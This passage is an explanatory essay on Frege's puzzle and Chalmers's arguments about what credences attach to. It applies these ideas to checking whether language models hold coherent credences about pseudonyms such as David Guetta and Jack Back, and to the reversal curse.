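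Changing a name differs slightly from reversing a sentence, because the question with the new name can require additional knowledge. Someone who knows that David Guetta is a DJ may never have heard that he is also Jack Back. Whether different answers about the two names are then a sign of incoherence depends on what propositions are.

### Frege's puzzle

"Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. Someone who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is bright and doubt that Phosphorus is. The philosopher Gottlob Frege asked how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be informative when "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial.

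According to referentialism, a name contributes only the thing it refers to to the proposition a sentence expresses, so "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" express the same proposition. A person with credences of 0.90 in the first and 0.60 in the second then has two different credences in one proposition, which is incoherent. If the sentences express different propositions, the credences can be coherent.

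In *Probability and Propositions*, Chalmers argues against referentialism by considering how people should respond to evidence. Wanda Tinasky was the pseudonym of someone who wrote letters to newspapers in northern California in the 1980s. Suppose a scholar thinks the author was either Thomas Pynchon or a little-known poet, Tom Hawkins, and gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. The scholar then finds similarities between the letters and Hawkins's writing that have a probability of 0.99 if Hawkins was Tinasky and 0.01 if not. By Bayes' theorem, the scholar's credence that Tinasky is Hawkins should rise to 0.99.

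If Hawkins wrote the letters, referentialism implies that "Tinasky is Hawkins" expresses the same proposition as "Tinasky is Tinasky". The scholar's credence in that proposition was already 1, so no evidence could have raised it.

Referentialism can also require people to change their credences without a good reason. In another of Chalmers's examples, Utterson thinks it 10% likely that Dr Jekyll has schizophrenia, but 90% likely if Jekyll has a certain property. Utterson then sees that Mr Hyde has the property, but he doesn't know that Hyde is Jekyll. On the referentialist view, he has still learned that Jekyll has the property and should raise the 10% to 90%.

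A referentialist can reply that the rules of probability apply only to ideal thinkers, who would know that Jekyll is Hyde. Chalmers answers that Utterson could be a perfect reasoner and still not know this. Someone who knew every true identity statement would know nearly everything and would hardly need probabilities.

### What a credence could attach to

Philosophers have proposed several alternatives to referentialism about credences. The table shows what each view implies about the credences of 0.90 and 0.60.

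| A credence attaches to | Are 0.90 and 0.60 coherent? |
|---|---|
| A proposition about Venus itself | No |
| That proposition under a guise, or way of thinking of the planet | They can be |
| A sentence | They can be |
| A set of possibilities in which the names may pick out different things | They can be |

The second view keeps the referentialist proposition but adds that people believe it under one guise or another. Chalmers objects that evidence about something under one guise often affects credences under another, and that a separate set of probabilities for each guise gives no rule for this. Attaching credences to pairs of guise and proposition solves the problem, but credences then no longer attach to the referentialist's proposition itself.

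Chalmers raises several problems for treating sentences as the objects of credence, though they may seem the natural choice for a language model. A German speaker may wonder whether two names refer to the same person when English has only one name for that person. People also have credences they do not put into words, as when someone in a hall of mirrors wonders whether the ball they see on the left is the ball they see on the right. This last problem matters less for a model that only processes text.

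A more serious problem is that sentences alone do not explain why some credences must be equal to or higher than others. The earlier explanation of entailment used sets of possibilities for this. If credences attached only to sentences, a model would make no mistake in being confident of "The USA is the most populous nation in North America" while doubting "The United States is the most populous nation in North America".

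Chalmers prefers the last view. Each possibility in the set also includes a position within it, such as a person at a certain time. Whether a possibility belongs to the set for "Hesperus is Phosphorus" depends on how confident a thinker should be in that sentence after learning that the possibility is actual. The description of the possibility must not use either name. If the thinker learns that people see one planet in the evening and another in the morning, the thinker should reject the sentence. The two names therefore lead to different sets, although both refer to Venus. This test is an idealization, because such descriptions would be far too long for anyone to grasp.

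Even if the credences of 0.90 and 0.60 concern two different propositions, they limit the credence that Hesperus is Phosphorus to at most 0.70. If Hesperus is Phosphorus, then either both are bright or neither is, so the difference of 0.30 can come only from possibilities in which they are distinct.

We can use this to test a model's coherence without settling the philosophical dispute. Suppose a model's credence is 0.95 that David Guetta is a DJ and 0.30 that Jack Back is. Its credence that they are the same person should then be at most 0.35. If it is 0.99, the three figures are incoherent on every view in the table that relates credences to possibilities. Nishida and colleagues did not ask the models whether the two names had the same bearer, so we cannot tell from their results whether the models were incoherent or did not know the pseudonym.

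The puzzle also affects class probabilities. Suppose a model names the author of a book as "Mark Twain" with probability 0.50 and as "Samuel Clemens" with probability 0.20. An evaluator who knows that both names refer to the same man adds these to get 0.70. If the model treats them as two people, 0.70 can at most be its credence that one or the other wrote the book. On Chalmers's view, its credence that Twain wrote it could still be 0.50.

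### Failed recall, no belief or belief under a guise

Guises can explain the different answers about David Guetta and Jack Back, but not the reversal curse. "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" contains the same name and description as its reverse, so reversing the order gives no new way of thinking about her. On Chalmers's account, the two sentences are also true in the same possibilities. A model that understands both but gives them different credences is incoherent.

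The 2023 results do not show that the fine-tuned models had different credences, because the researchers measured only whether the models could produce the right name. People can also fail to recall a name they would recognize at once. Failed recall best explains most reversal errors in current models, since GPT-5 recognizes answers it cannot produce, and reasoning closes most of the gap.

The fine-tuned GPT-3 models are harder to assess. They answered new phrasings in the trained order, so they had learned more than a fixed string. But 30 paraphrases of one sentence may have taught them only what to write after "Daphne Barrington". If credences are states that explain what an agent does in many tasks, as Keeling and Street hold, such a narrow ability is weak evidence of a credence. The evidence would be stronger if the models also used the fact to judge the reversed statement or to decide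 whom to invite to a screening of the film.

A model may assign "Tom Cruise" a near-zero probability after a question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son because it fails to recall the answer, does not know it, or believes someone else is her son. Asking the model whether Tom Cruise is her son, and then who his mother is, would help distinguish these cases.
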